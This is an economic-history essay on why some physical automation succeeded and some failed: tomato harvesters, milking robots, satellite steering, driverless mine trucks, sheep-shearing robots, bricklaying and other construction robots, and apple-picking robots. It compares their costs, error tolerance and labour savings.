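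California's processing-tomato growers expected to lose most of their pickers when the bracero guest-worker programme ended, and the industry mechanised "almost overnight", in the words of UC Davis. Hand harvesting had accounted for almost 50% of the cost of producing the crop, according to figures from the agricultural economist Wallace Huffman in Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). The first harvester cut that share to 33%, and by 1979, with electronic sorters, it was 16%. If the other costs per ton stayed the same, the first machine halved the cost of harvesting, and the sorters brought the total reduction to about 80%. By 2010, harvesting a ton took 92% less labour than by hand. Output grew from about 2.5 million tons a year in the 1960s to 10 or 11 million in 2008–2009, which Huffman attributes partly to the harvester.

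Flaws in the crop mattered little. FERN, a food and farming news organisation, notes that the new tomato was bland but went into foods with plenty of sugar and salt. Dented tomatoes also make the same ketchup as perfect ones. Fresh tomatoes, however, have to look good in a shop, and workers in some places still pick them by hand.

The tomato harvester displaced thousands of farm workers, most of them Mexican-American, and drove most tomato growers out of business. Its development also led to a major lawsuit against the University of California.

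### Milking robots

Dutch developers unveiled the first box-shaped milking robot in 1992, and sales began soon afterwards. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, describe how it works:

1. A cow walks up to the stall when she chooses. A sensor in her collar identifies her, and the gate opens only if she is due for milking.
2. The stall gives her some concentrated feed, which is the main reason she comes.
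3. The robot washes her teats, locates them with lasers, ultrasound or another method, and attaches four cups one after another.
4. Sensors measure the yield and quality of the milk from each quarter of the udder.
5. The cups come off, the robot applies iodine against infection, and the cow leaves.

The cow walks to a fixed place and stands still to eat, so the robot doesn't have to find or catch her. This arrangement probably costs the farmer more than the robot alone. On American farms that use robots, the newest barn averages 9 years old, compared with 17 on farms that don't, which suggests that many farmers install robots when they rebuild.

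By 2017 farms worldwide had more than 35,000 milking robots, the vast majority in Europe. In the United States, farms with robots produced 6% of the milk in 2021, up from 4% in 2016. Adoption was highest among farms with 150 to 499 cows, at 13%. Very large American farms mostly use milking parlours, where hired workers, nearly all of them immigrants, milk many cows at once.

The economic case for milking robots depends heavily on how one values a farm family's time. During the survey years a robot cost $150,000 to $200,000, needed $20,000 to $25,000 of maintenance a year, and could milk 50 to 70 cows. Taking the middle of each range and spreading the price over ten years gives about $40,000 a year for 60 cows. On robot farms with 50 to 149 cows, each cow gave 214 hundredweight of milk a year (a hundredweight is about 45 kilograms), so the robot cost about $3.10 per hundredweight before interest.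 Unpaid labour on those farms came to $5.30 per hundredweight, against $9.22 on farms in the same size class without robots. That saving of $3.92 would cover the cost of the robot with less than a dollar left over. The comparison overstates the labour saved, because the robot farms were larger on average (117 cows against 82) and would have needed less labour per cow anyway, but it also leaves out what a robot saves on ordinary milking equipment.

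In herds of 150 to 499 cows, paid labour cost $1.17 per hundredweight on farms with robots and $2.10 on farms without them. But the farmers with robots worked more hours per hundredweight themselves. This fits a warning in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, that the net saving in labour is unclear because someone with more skill, and perhaps higher pay, still has to monitor the system.

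McFadden and Raff then estimated the effect on net returns, which are a dairy's income minus all costs, including a wage for the family's unpaid hours. A regression that controlled for herd size, location and other characteristics put the gain from a robot at $1.00 per hundredweight, but the true gain could be zero (p = 0.18). Farms that buy robots may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure, such as the farmer's attitude to technology. To allow for this, McFadden and Raff used a model that first predicts which farms will buy a robot and then relates that prediction, rather than the actual purchase, to net returns. The estimate rose to $3.15, or 13% of the price of milk. The gain cannot be meaningfully expressed as a percentage rise in profit because average net returns in the sample were negative.

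The estimate is uncertain because it triples when the method changes. Two Dutch studies that McFadden and Raff cite, one of 62 farms and one of 400, found no difference in margins between farms with and without milking robots, although the smaller study found a higher margin per full-time worker. A simulation of American farms with 120 and 240 cows found that robots were more profitable than parlours, provided that milking labour fell to 45 minutes per robot, yields rose slightly, the robot lasted ten years, and no new building was needed. Many farmers may buy robots mainly to stop milking at fixed hours, which is a good reason even if profits barely change.

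### Steering by satellite

Satellite steering, or autosteer, does much less than a milking robot. A receiver uses GPS signals to work out the tractor's position, and a controller turns the wheels to keep the tractor on a planned line. The driver stays in the cab. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service lists the benefits as fewer errors, less fatigue and time for other tasks.

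Farmers used autosteer on 5.3% of American corn acreage in 2001. By 2016 they used it on 58%, according to USDA findings reported by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* shows that 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used autosteer in 2023. Small farms use it far less. *More than 50% Use Precision Technology in Top Row-Crop States*, a news report on another USDA survey, gives 27% as the share of all American farms that used any precision technology in 2023, including drones and soil mapping.

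An earlier study of corn farms, which McFadden and Raff summarise, found that precision tools in general had small positive effects on profit. Autosteer could spread without a large gain because the American government had already paid for the satellites, farmers did not have to alter their fields, and the driver can take the wheel if the signal drops out. In the cost formula, autosteer adds nothing to the attendant's pay, because the driver was already in the cab.

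### Driverless haul trucks

Trucks in open-pit mines carry up to several hundred tonnes of rock from the digging face to a crusher or a dump. In a driverless system, each truck uses satellite positioning to follow a digital map of the haul roads, and a central computer assigns its next trip. The truck stops if its sensors detect something in the way.

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into commercial service in 2008. Caterpillar deployed its first six in 2013 and had more than 150 at work five years later (Caterpillar, 2018). Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022) puts the number above 550. Mining Technology reports that the data company GlobalData counted 3,832 driverless haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier. China accounted for 87% of the increase, going from 562 trucks to 2,090, while Australia had 1,024. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th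 very large driverless truck in April 2026 (Mining Connection, *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck*, 2026). Chinese suppliers now claim far more, and one of them, EACON, says it has delivered over 3,000, according to the mining magazine Skillings. These totals are cumulative deliveries, so they are not directly comparable with a count of trucks in operation.

CCE Online News, a construction trade publication, estimates that haulage makes up 40–60% of a mine's operating costs, which makes it an attractive target for automation. A mine can also keep a truck busy almost all the time. Caterpillar expected its trucks to move over 1.4 billion tonnes in 2022, or about 7,000 tonnes per truck per day on average. A truck that runs all 8,760 hours of the year needs more than four drivers who each work 2,000 hours, while a driverless truck has no shift changes or breaks.

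Manufacturers report most of the published gains. Komatsu reports longer tyre and brake life, lower maintenance costs and higher utilisation, but Skillings cautions that these results depend on road quality, traffic layout and how the mine dispatches its trucks. CiDi, a Chinese supplier, reports about one remote supervisor per 100 trucks at some sites. Pitts, in the same magazine, warns against treating that ratio as a general standard, since it varies with the site and with how often a person is needed.

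The mine has to set up and maintain the conditions that make this possible. Skillings lists reliable communications, rules for how driverless and manned machines interact, strict procedures for anyone who enters the area, and maps that staff update as routes change. These requirements are easier to meet in a mine than on a city street, because mines were already closed industrial sites with their own roads, and the company that buys the trucks also makes the traffic rules.

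### The sheep-shearing robots

Australian engineers performed the first automated shearing strokes in 1975 (Fitch, Alempijevic and colleagues, 2018, *Scoping Study on Semi-Autonomous Shearing*). Shearing was expensive and hard on the back, and Australia had many sheep. A research group led by James Trevelyan at the University of Western Australia built a robot called Shear Magic. The company Merino Wool Harvesting developed a rival with money from the agricultural firm Elders IXL.

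A shearer has to run a powered comb and cutter just above the skin of an animal that is breathing, may struggle, and has folds and loose skin under thick wool. Trevelyan (1989), in *Sensing and control for sheep shearing robots*, wrote that this takes a delicate touch and fast reactions, but also a large workspace and considerable strength. Fitch and colleagues describe how Shear Magic went about it:

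1. A person lifted the sheep onto a holding machine and restrained it. The machine moved the sheep into a different position for each part of the body, so that the skin was stretched into an outward curve.
2. A vision system located the sheep and estimated the shape of its body under about ten centimetres of fleece. The computer stored this shape as a row of parallel curves.
3. A hydraulic arm moved the cutter along the curves.
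4. Sensors near the cutter corrected its path. One kind measured capacitance, an electrical property that changes with distance from the skin. Another measured resistance, which changes when the cutter touches flesh. For this the robot passed a small current through the sheep, with an electrode at its mouth.
5. A person inspected the animal and removed any wool that the robot had missed.

The shape in step 2 was only a first guess, and steps 3 and 4 compensated for its errors. Trevelyan's team considered guiding the cutter by how hard it pressed on the body, but decided this was too difficult because some parts of a sheep are much stiffer than others. Water or urine in the wool upset the electrical sensing, and conductivity differed from sheep to sheep. The vision system also needed help from the operator. If the sheep moved at the wrong moment during measurement, for example, someone had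 to measure the height of a shorn patch by hand.

By the late 1980s, engineers could repeatedly demonstrate fully automated sheep shearing. In July 1989 the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* described Merino Wool Harvesting's version in *Robot shearing on trial* (Papers Past). Clamps held the sheep's legs while two robot arms on a semi-trailer removed the main fleece in 90 to 100 seconds, and people sheared the belly, neck, legs and rear. The company expected field trials in 1990 and perhaps production in 1991. It promised fleece without skin pieces or second cuts, and sheep without wounds.

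The company claimed the robot could shear 300 sheep in an eight-hour shift, or one every 96 seconds. That is the bare shearing time, so the robot could reach 300 only if nothing went wrong and loading the sheep took no extra time. The company conceded that most shearers were faster. It priced a unit at about $250,000 and estimated the cost at $2.30 a sheep if the unit worked two shifts a day. Spread over five years of 100 working days each, the purchase price comes to 83 cents a sheep. Most of the $2.30 must therefore have covered other expenses, presumably wages, upkeep and interest, which a cheaper robot would not have eliminated.

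Fitch and colleagues attribute the end of development to a funding crisis in the wool industry. In early 1991 the Australian government suspended the scheme that had guaranteed a minimum price for wool. By then the scheme had a stockpile of 4.7 million bales, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Bardsley (1994) records in *The collapse of the Australian wool reserve price scheme* that the price fell overnight from 700 cents a kilo to 430. This drop of nearly 40% left the industry with little to spend on robots.

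The crash explains the timing better than it explains the decades that followed, when wool prices recovered, skilled shearers became hard to find, and computers and sensors improved enormously, yet no shearing robot came to market. In the 2018 study commissioned by Australian Wool Innovation, the industry's research body, Fitch and colleagues concluded that holding and moving the sheep accounted for most of the complexity, and hence the cost, of an automatic system. A shearer makes roughly a thousand or more small adjustments to the animal with knees, elbows and the free hand, and each posture that a robot had to reproduce might need its own research project. They suggested that people shear the awkward parts first and a robot take only the valuable wool on the upper body, which was close to what Merino Wool Harvesting had planned in 1989. At a workshop for the study, shearers imitated a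 robot arm by resting a sheep on two half logs and shearing its top half with one hand, which they could do without turning the animal.

The industry has since looked for easier targets. From 2019, engineers at the University of Technology Sydney worked with Australian Wool Innovation to automate wool handling after shearing. Australian Wool Innovation also funds research into biological ways to weaken wool so that it comes off more easily, which amounts to changing the sheep, as Hanna changed the tomato. BioClip, an earlier product of this kind, lost favour because farmers reported losing animals and said it took too much labour.

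### What the successes share

| | Who adapted the surroundings | Effect of an error | Keeping bystanders away | Working time | What it replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato harvester | A public university bred the plant, once | Some bruised or wasted fruit | Easy in a field; sorters ride on the machine | Harvest season only | Picking, and later most sorting |
| Milking robot | The farmer, in one barn | Usually a delayed milking | The stall encloses the cow | Day and night, all year | Milking, but not care of the herd |
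| Satellite steering | The government provided satellites | The driver corrects it | The driver watches | Whenever the tractor is in the field | Steering only |
| Haul truck | The mine, on its own site | A stopped truck, or rarely a serious crash | The mine controls entry | Nearly all hours | The driver |
| Shearing robot | The developers, with a holding machine for every unit | A wounded sheep or damaged fleece | Easy, but the sheep itself moves | Shearing season, at many farms | Part of the shearer's job |

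The successful projects either spread the cost of adapting the surroundings over many users or spent the money on a fixed site. Hanna's tomato cost the least per user, since every grower could plant it. A dairy barn or a mine serves only one owner, but for years. The shearing robot needed a holding machine at every farm, and that machine had to fit each sheep individually because sheep vary within a flock.

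Long working hours helped the milking robot and the haul truck. The tomato harvester stands idle for most of the year, but it was still profitable because it replaced so many pickers at once in a job that had made up half the cost of the crop. The shearing robot had neither advantage. A milking robot with 60 cows that each come three times a day does about 66,000 milkings a year. Farmers usually shear a sheep once a year, so a shearing robot would need 66,000 sheep to do as many jobs. Merino Wool Harvesting therefore put its robot on a trailer and hoped to sell to contractors, who would have had to find enough flocks to keep it busy.

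The clearest difference between the shearing robot and the tomato harvester is how much error each could tolerate. Both handle soft, irregular living things, but the harvester could spoil some tomatoes, whereas the shearing robot could not be allowed to cut the sheep. Haul trucks are harder to explain this way, because a collision with a loaded truck can kill. Mines manage that risk by keeping people out of the area, and a truck can stop if it may not be safe to continue. A shearing robot could also stop, but a person would then have to finish shearing the sheep.

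Of the four successes, only the haul truck replaced a whole job. Automating part of a job can be enough if the people who remain would have been there anyway. A tractor needs a driver with or without autosteer, and a dairy farm needs somebody to look after the cows. By contrast, Sharon Parker, who studies the design of work, points out in an essay for Transformative Work Design that even with a good shearing robot, someone still has to catch the sheep, lock it in position, put it back and sort the wool. Merino Wool Harvesting also needed shearers for the belly, neck, legs and rear. Once they had caught a sheep and started on it, most of those shearers could have taken off the rest of the fleece faster than the robot.

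## Robots on ordinary building sites, 2010 to 2025

From about 2010, new firms tried to put robots on building sites. Japan's contractors had developed robots mainly for their own projects, but most of the new firms were start-ups that had to find customers. Some of the most expensive attempts were in bricklaying, which looks ideal for a machine because a house takes thousands of nearly identical units and lifting them wears out workers' backs. Inventors were patenting bricklaying machines by 1899, but the early ones did not get much further than demonstrations.

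### Laying a brick wall

The job goes roughly like this:

1. Setting out. The mason uses a surveying instrument and string lines to work out where the bricks go. Even skilled masons find the first brick hard to place, according to Salar al Khafaji, head of the Amsterdam robot company Monumental, in Mereu's *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026).
2. Mortar. The mason spreads a mix of sand, cement and water. Its stiffness changes when somebody moves or shakes it, and differs from batch to batch. Masons adjust by feel.
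3. Placing. Bricks vary slightly in size, so the mason taps each one until it lines up with the string. An error in one row carries into the next.
4. Corners and openings. The mason cuts bricks, overlaps them at corners, and leaves gaps for doors and windows. A lintel, a short beam, carries the bricks above each gap.
5. Wall ties. Metal ties hold an outer brick wall to the structure behind it.
6. Height. As the wall rises, the crew raises the scaffolding and carries materials up.
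7. Joints. Before the mortar sets, the mason scrapes off the excess and smooths what is left.

The table compares three systems. Construction Robotics, a New York State firm, built SAM100 (SAM stands for semi-automated mason). FBR, an Australian company, built Hadrian X. The third system is from Monumental, which started in 2021.

| Step | SAM100 | Hadrian X | Monumental's robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
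| Mortar | Robot | None, the robot applies adhesive | Robot |
| Placing | Robot, with masons levelling some bricks | Robot | Robot |
| Corners and openings | Masons | Robot, which also cuts blocks | Masons at first, now mostly the robot; masons fit lintels |
| Ties or steel reinforcement | Masons | Workers | Mason (in 2024) |
| Height | Rides on a scaffold that the crew raises | Boom reaches from a truck | Robot drives onto a scissor lift |
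| Joints | Masons | No mortar to smooth | Mason (in 2024) |

### SAM100

Waldman's *What happens when a robot can lay bricks?* describes the first brick that SAM laid on a real building, in October 2013. An industrial arm picked up the brick, held it against a nozzle that squirted mortar, and set it on the wall. This took 50 seconds, and then the 5,000-pound machine got stuck.

The bricklaying robot SAM improved a great deal. *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019) reports that it laid a brick every eight to 12 seconds on a navy dormitory in Illinois. Twenty masons still worked there, but they now spent more of their time on quality and cleaning joints.

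Komatsu's *The top reasons why robots are suited for construction work* gives SAM's output as 3,000 bricks a day, which would take 6.7 to 10 hours without a pause at eight to 12 seconds a brick. A blog post, Neuroject's *6 Examples of Robotic Bricklaying and On‑Site Assembly in Construction*, describes a slower pace of 200 to 250 bricks an hour on one project. Five masons worked beside the machine there, loading and monitoring it and doing the corners, window openings and cleaning. The gain was therefore smaller than a comparison with a single mason, who might lay 250 bricks in a day, would imply.

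Five masons working with SAM and laying 1,600 to 2,000 bricks in an eight-hour day averaged 320 to 400 each, 30–60% more than by hand. The same wall would have taken 6.4 to eight masons without SAM, so the machine saved 1.4 to three masons. At $40 an hour and 1,500 hours a year, that saving was worth about $85,000 to $180,000 a year. Construction Robotics charged between $75,000 and $500,000 for its machines. If SAM was at the top of that range, it cost $100,000 a year over five years, before maintenance, moving, and the technician who came with it. It could pay for itself on a good site that kept it busy all year, but there was little margin for idle weeks.

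Suitable sites were also limited. SAM works well on long straight walls, but company co-founder Scott Peters says in ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that it isn't meant for walls with many changes of direction. On short walls it had trouble outperforming masons. Small changes elsewhere on the site could also stop it. On one job, nobody had braced the wall strongly enough for SAM's heavy platform, and the project slowed down. On another, the masons changed the size of the bricks, and the engineers had to redo the digital map of brick positions.

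By late 2019, Construction Robotics had used its machines on 165 sites in three countries over three years. That figure counts sites rather than machines and includes the company's other product, a lifting aid, so the number of SAMs in use was certainly smaller. The company later marketed the lifting aid more prominently than SAM.

### Why a wall cannot miss 1% of its bricks

Potter, cited earlier on Japan's climbing factories, explains the contrast with farming by pointing out that a harvester acts as a filter. An ear of corn is wider than its stalk, so a machine that pulls stalks through a narrow gap pops the ears off without having to locate them. Some ears get lost, and if the machine misses 1% of the crop, the farmer loses about 1% of the income from it.

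Every brick in a wall has a particular place, so a robot that misses 1% of the 10,000 bricks in a house leaves 100 holes. Somebody has to find and fill each one, probably after the robot has moved on. The failure rate in the cost formula may be the same as the harvester's, but each failure costs far more than the brick. At SAM's speed, a 1% failure rate also means one intervention every 13 to 20 minutes, so a person has to stay with the machine all day.

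Masons can correct a crooked brick fairly cheaply while the mortar is wet, so a bricklaying robot can make some errors if a mason follows close behind it. SAM's crews worked this way, which is a large part of why they stayed big. Large errors that nobody sees until the mortar hardens cost much more to fix.

### The lifting aid that masons liked

MULE, the other machine from Construction Robotics, is a 12-foot arm that takes the weight of a concrete block, or anything else up to 135 pounds, while a mason guides it into place. The mason still decides where the block goes, levels it and deals with the mortar.

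The International Union of Bricklayers and Allied Craftworkers trained its members on both MULE and SAM but welcomed MULE more warmly. Bob Arnold, who ran the union's training arm, told Alsever that members felt SAM was replacing them and that "in a way, it could". Masons had little to fear from MULE because it reduces the strain on their backs and leaves the skilled work to them.

MULE also had the same kind of economic advantage as satellite steering on tractors, because its operator would have been there anyway. A failed lift delays one block, and the mason notices at once. MULE is also cheaper than SAM, if it accounts for the bottom of the company's price range. It seems to have sold much better than SAM, although it automates much less.

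### Hadrian X and its blocks

FBR's robot lays blocks 12 times the size of a standard brick and sticks them together with a fast-setting adhesive instead of mortar (Caballar, 2022, *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction*). Workers load blocks onto a truck. The machine identifies each block, cuts it if necessary, and carries it along a boom to a gripper at the end. Wind and vibration shake the boom, so the gripper corrects its position hundreds of times a second.

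FBR designed the block to suit the robot, much as Hanna bred a tomato to suit the harvester. Potter argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that bricks and timber are sized for people to lift, and that builders should redesign them for machines. However, while a tomato grower only had to plant a different seed, a builder who wants Hadrian X needs a supplier for the blocks and a house designed around them, and may need approval for a new kind of wall.

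The machine became much faster. Caballar gives a rate of one block every 45 to 55 seconds, or 65 to 80 an hour. In October 2025 a newer unit reached 285 an hour in a factory test, and about 36 square metres of wall an hour with large clay blocks. In the United States in 2024, FBR built ten demonstration homes and finished the walls of one in a single shift. These results make the company's accounts all the more striking:

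| Australian dollars | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.31 million | 0.55 million |
| Government research incentive | 3.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Loss | 83.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Cash at the end of the year | 101,170 | 27,814 |

FBR earned very little of its revenue from laying blocks. Its *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2025) attributes the rise in revenue in 2025 mainly to the sale of company properties. In the following year, according to its *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026), A$528,661 of the A$551,558 in revenue came from selling trucks it no longer needed. FBR earned no further revenue in the second half of that year. It first reported a loss of A$29.0 million for 2025, which rose to A$83.0 million after it wrote down the value of its robots and development work by A$52.2 million.

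In June 2025, FBR announced a memorandum to sell a Hadrian X for A$7.8 million. In August 2026, FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) still listed only a non-binding memorandum. By then the company had accumulated losses of A$204 million and expected its auditor to warn of material uncertainty about whether it could continue operating. It had also borrowed A$700,000 at 2.5% interest a week, part of it from one of its directors.

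FBR (2026) said in April that it was bringing its American machine home because a temporary exemption from US environmental and vehicle rules was about to expire. The company also sells its stabilising technology for other work. An American firm placed its first binding but conditional order for a welding robot, worth A$990,000, for use in barge manufacturing.

### Selling walls instead of robots

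Monumental's robots use ordinary bricks and mortar. Because the bricks are the contractor's own, regulators have nothing new to approve. One robot lays the bricks while two others fetch supplies. Kahn (2024) reports in *Startup emerges from stealth with $25 million for robots that lay bricks* that the parts cost about $25,000, a tenth of what competing robots cost. The company keeps the robots and charges by the brick or square metre, like any other subcontractor. In *He sold his last company to Palantir*, Lazarus (2026) blames earlier failures on business models that required contractors to bet heavily on unproven machines.

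Monumental's first robots could not build corners, so the company paid masons to build them and absorbed the cost. This let it work on real sites before the robots were ready, and there it ran into problems nobody had planned for. One customer supplied pitch-black bricks, which the vision system could not recognise because it had been trained on red and lighter ones. Al Khafaji told Wessling (2026), in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, that the team had to retrain the system.

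By August 2026 Monumental had more than 150 robots and had worked on more than 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. It worked on nearly half of those homes in the three months to July, according to Bricks & Bytes, a construction newsletter. I amsterdam's *Monumental raises 32 million to scale its construction robots* reports that the company has over 20 customers, so it is now making repeated sales.

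The growth doesn't yet prove that the robots save labour. In 2024 a team of robots laid bricks about as fast as one mason, and the service included a human bricklayer who watched over them and did the rest of the work. Any saving in labour therefore depends on how many teams one person can look after. Al Khafaji had expected to have to charge less than masons, but found that contractors cared more about getting the wall finished than about the price, because bricklayers were so scarce.

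Use of the European block-laying robot WLTR is another indicator of demand. InternetUA's *У Франції розробили робота-муляра, здатного звести 60 квадратних метрів стіни за день* (2026) reports 12 machines in use and more than 55,000 square metres of wall built since the first prototype in 2021. At the top speed of 60 square metres a day, that is about 76 days of work per machine in five years. The fleet was smaller at first and the robots probably ran below top speed, so each worked more days than this on average, but the figure is still low for an expensive machine.

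### Printing, tying, drilling and sanding

Some robots with narrower jobs have done better than the bricklayers. Bricks & Bytes' *Why Most Robotics Pilots Die on the Jobsite* summarises a report by three investment firms, which found that contractors were using robots repeatedly for four kinds of work. Two of these, layout and tying reinforcement, take place on ordinary building floors. (The others are digging and site photography.)

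Layout means marking on a concrete floor where the walls, pipes and cables will go. Workers traditionally do it with tape measures and chalk. Dusty Robotics, a Californian firm, makes a small wheeled robot that prints the lines from the digital plans. Systems of this kind cover 40,000 to 70,000 square feet a shift and take seven to ten days off the schedule of a large commercial project. They cost $8,000 to $12,000 a month by subscription, which suits contractors better than buying, because a building of 500,000 square feet needs only seven to 13 shifts of work. The robot touches only the floor, so it avoids most of the difficulty that bricks and mortar cause. Its main weakness is that everyone has to agree on a final plan first, because otherwise it prints the wrong lines.

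Before pouring a concrete slab, workers lay a mat of crossing steel bars and spend days bent over, tying the crossings with wire. TyBot, from the American firm Advanced Construction Robotics, travels on a gantry above the mat, finds the crossings with cameras and ties them. On large mats, robots of this type cut tying time from 12 days to between four and six. People still have to place the bars unless another machine does it, and small or irregular mats provide too little work for the robot. Specialist reinforcement contractors adopt it fastest because they can use it on one project after another. Toggle, a New York firm, moved the work off site and had industrial robots assemble cages of bars.

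Ceilings need thousands of holes for the anchors that hold pipes and ducts. In 2020 the toolmaker Hilti introduced Jaibot, a robot that drills these holes while a worker moves it from place to place. It takes the positions of the holes from a digital model of the building, so, like the layout robots, it depends on the model being accurate. Hilti already sold drills and anchors to the same contractors, so it did not have to build a business on one robot.

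Finishing drywall is harder. Workers fill the seams between boards with compound, let it dry, and sand it until no joint shows, and small flaws are visible even under a coat of paint. Canvas built robots for this work but did not last as an independent firm, and Oshkosh, an American maker of trucks and lifting equipment, bought its core technology at the start of 2026. Al Khafaji says this phase of construction has attracted even less interest from robot firms than building the shell has.

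The investors' report attributes most failed pilots to the contractors' organisation: nobody on the site feels responsible for the robot, managers choose a chaotic site for the first trial, or one project pays for lessons that benefit the whole company. These explanations are plausible, but they are also what investors in robot firms would prefer to believe. A machine that works only on the right project, with a finished plan and a dedicated member of staff, has a high integration cost whoever is to blame when a pilot fails.

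### Shimizu tries again

Shimizu, which had built the SSR-1 fireproofing robot in 1983, developed a new generation of robots in the 2010s and showed them to reporters in 2018, as Bloomberg's *The Final Robotics Frontier* describes. One robot welded steel. Robo-Carrier, an automated forklift, navigated with laser rangefinders. Robo-Buddy lifted and installed ceiling panels of up to 30 kilograms, more than twice the weight that CFR-1 had handled in the 1980s. The new machines could sense much more of their surroundings than the old ones, but without clear regulations they could work autonomously only at night and on weekends.

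Large labour savings on these tasks reduced the total labour on a building only slightly. Masahiro Indo, a general manager at Shimizu, estimated that the robots would save about 1% of the labour on a typical high-rise, and said that even 10% would be difficult. A 30-storey tower takes around half a million working days, so 1% is about 5,000 days. If the robots cut the labour on their tasks by 70–80%, a 1% overall saving implies that those tasks made up only about 1.3% of the job. Most of the remaining labour was inside the building, on work that none of the robots could do.

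### Katerra

Katerra, an American start-up, tried to do as little work as possible on the building site. It planned to combine design, materials, factory production and construction in one company, and it raised more than $1 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It went bankrupt in 2021.

Like Japan's climbing factories, Katerra's plants needed a steady flow of similar buildings to earn back their cost. Potter, a former Katerra engineer, pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some American builders cut costs with factory-like methods after the Second World War, but they were building thousands of houses in one place. Precise factory parts can also cause trouble on site, where a steel frame may be an inch out of position and somebody has to make the panel fit it.

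### Would more money or time have helped?

These firms may have had viable machines and simply run out of money, and FBR's history gives this some support. It had a prototype in 2005, stopped work when the financial crisis came in 2008, and resumed only in 2014. Hadrian's speed then rose roughly fourfold between the figures Caballar gives and the 2025 test, but by the time the faster version passed that test, FBR could hardly pay its bills. Monumental's robots also improved through time on real sites, learning to build corners while customers were already paying for walls.

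FBR's shareholders had put in A$207 million, and Katerra had more than $1 billion in funding. Construction robotics also raised $1.36 billion of venture funding in the first three quarters of 2025, 37% of all the money going into construction technology. CRH, a large building-materials group, paid FBR about A$3 million in fees over two years and watched it build ten homes. CRH's option to form a joint venture ended in February 2025, and FBR announced no venture afterwards.

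The price of the machine is a better explanation. A Hadrian X priced at A$7.8 million costs A$1.56 million a year over five years, before wages, maintenance and blocks. If it builds the walls of 200 homes a year, that is A$7,800 a home. At the pace of the American demonstration, ten homes in a little over four months, it would be about A$56,000. A faster machine helps only if builders have enough homes ready for it, and it competes with a few workers. Potter estimates that the walls a 3D printer can print are only 7% or 8% of a building's value, and that two or three workers can put them up fairly quickly.

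More money could have kept FBR going, but it would not have changed this calculation unless FBR had used it to build a much cheaper machine or find far more work for each one. Monumental has built a cheaper machine with about $60 million of investment, and it bears the risk of idle robots itself.

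## Fruit-picking and weeding robots, 2010 to 2026

A tomato harvester can tear up whole plants because the tomatoes will be made into ketchup. Apples for the fresh market have to arrive without marks, and machines that shake them out of the tree bruise too many, so a robot has to pick them one at a time, as people do. Researchers first managed this with a camera and an arm about 40 years ago, and several start-ups have since tried to commercialize it. No robot had come into commercial use in tree fruit by 2025, according to Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*. Weeding machines, which use similar cameras and software, have done better.

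### The picking cycle

For each fruit, the robot has to do the following:

1. Find it. Software picks out the fruit in a camera image and works out how far away it is. Leaves and branches hide part of the crop. From a single viewpoint, a camera sees 40–70% of the fruit on a citrus tree and 78–92% on apple trees trained into a V shape.
2. Judge whether it is ripe, usually by colour and size. Pickers go through many apple varieties twice because the fruit does not all ripen together.
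3. Reach past leaves, branches and wires without knocking the fruit away.
4. Detach it by twisting, pulling or cutting, without bruising it or pulling off its neighbours.
5. Carry it back and set it down gently enough that it reaches the bin undamaged.

The success rates of the steps multiply, so five steps at 95% each give only 77%, as Vougioukas and colleagues point out.

Older robots were well below that. *Harvesting robots for high-value crops* (Bac, van Henten and colleagues, 2014) reviewed about fifty projects. On average, the robots located 85% of the fruit, detached 75% and harvested 66% overall. They took 33 seconds per fruit and damaged 5% of the fruit and 45% of the stalks.

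### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent field trial tested an apple-picking robot from Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026, *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*). Its two arms sit one above the other on a trailer. Each is a hollow tube with a silicone suction cup at the end, which grips an apple and turns 180 degrees to break the stem. In October 2025 the team tested the robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State, one with trees trained into a flat wall and the other with tall, slim trees. The robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts, and each arm took 7.53 seconds per attempt. The result excludes some of the roughly 250 trees in the trial, where the team was still calibrating or tuning the robot.

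With both arms working, the robot picks an apple about every 4.7 seconds. Renfu Lu, one of the researchers, puts it at four to five seconds in FreshFruitPortal's *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate* and expects the robot to reach two or three. A person takes about 2.6 seconds, based on the 1.5 hours per bin of some 2,100 apples in Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues (2025), *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands*.

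The 4.7 seconds also excludes the time spent moving between stops. The robot made about nine attempts at each stop, which took roughly half a minute, and then a person drove the tractor forward and adjusted the platform. So the machine occupied one person almost continuously and picked little more than half of what that person could have picked by hand.

Zhu and colleagues inspected some of the fruit after a month in cold storage. Of the apples the robot had picked at close to full speed, 2.4% had bruises and 11.8% had punctured skin, compared with 1.3% and 6.5% of hand-picked apples. A third had lost their stems.

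Trials on other crops have been much smaller. In *CLASP* (2026), a blueberry robot succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts on a research farm in Georgia, but its gripper worked at only 58% of the speed of hand picking, even without counting the slower steps of finding and reaching the fruit. In *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026), a robot picked 30 of 47 real peppers from artificial plants indoors, at about 69 seconds each. In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter narrowly missed the stalk.

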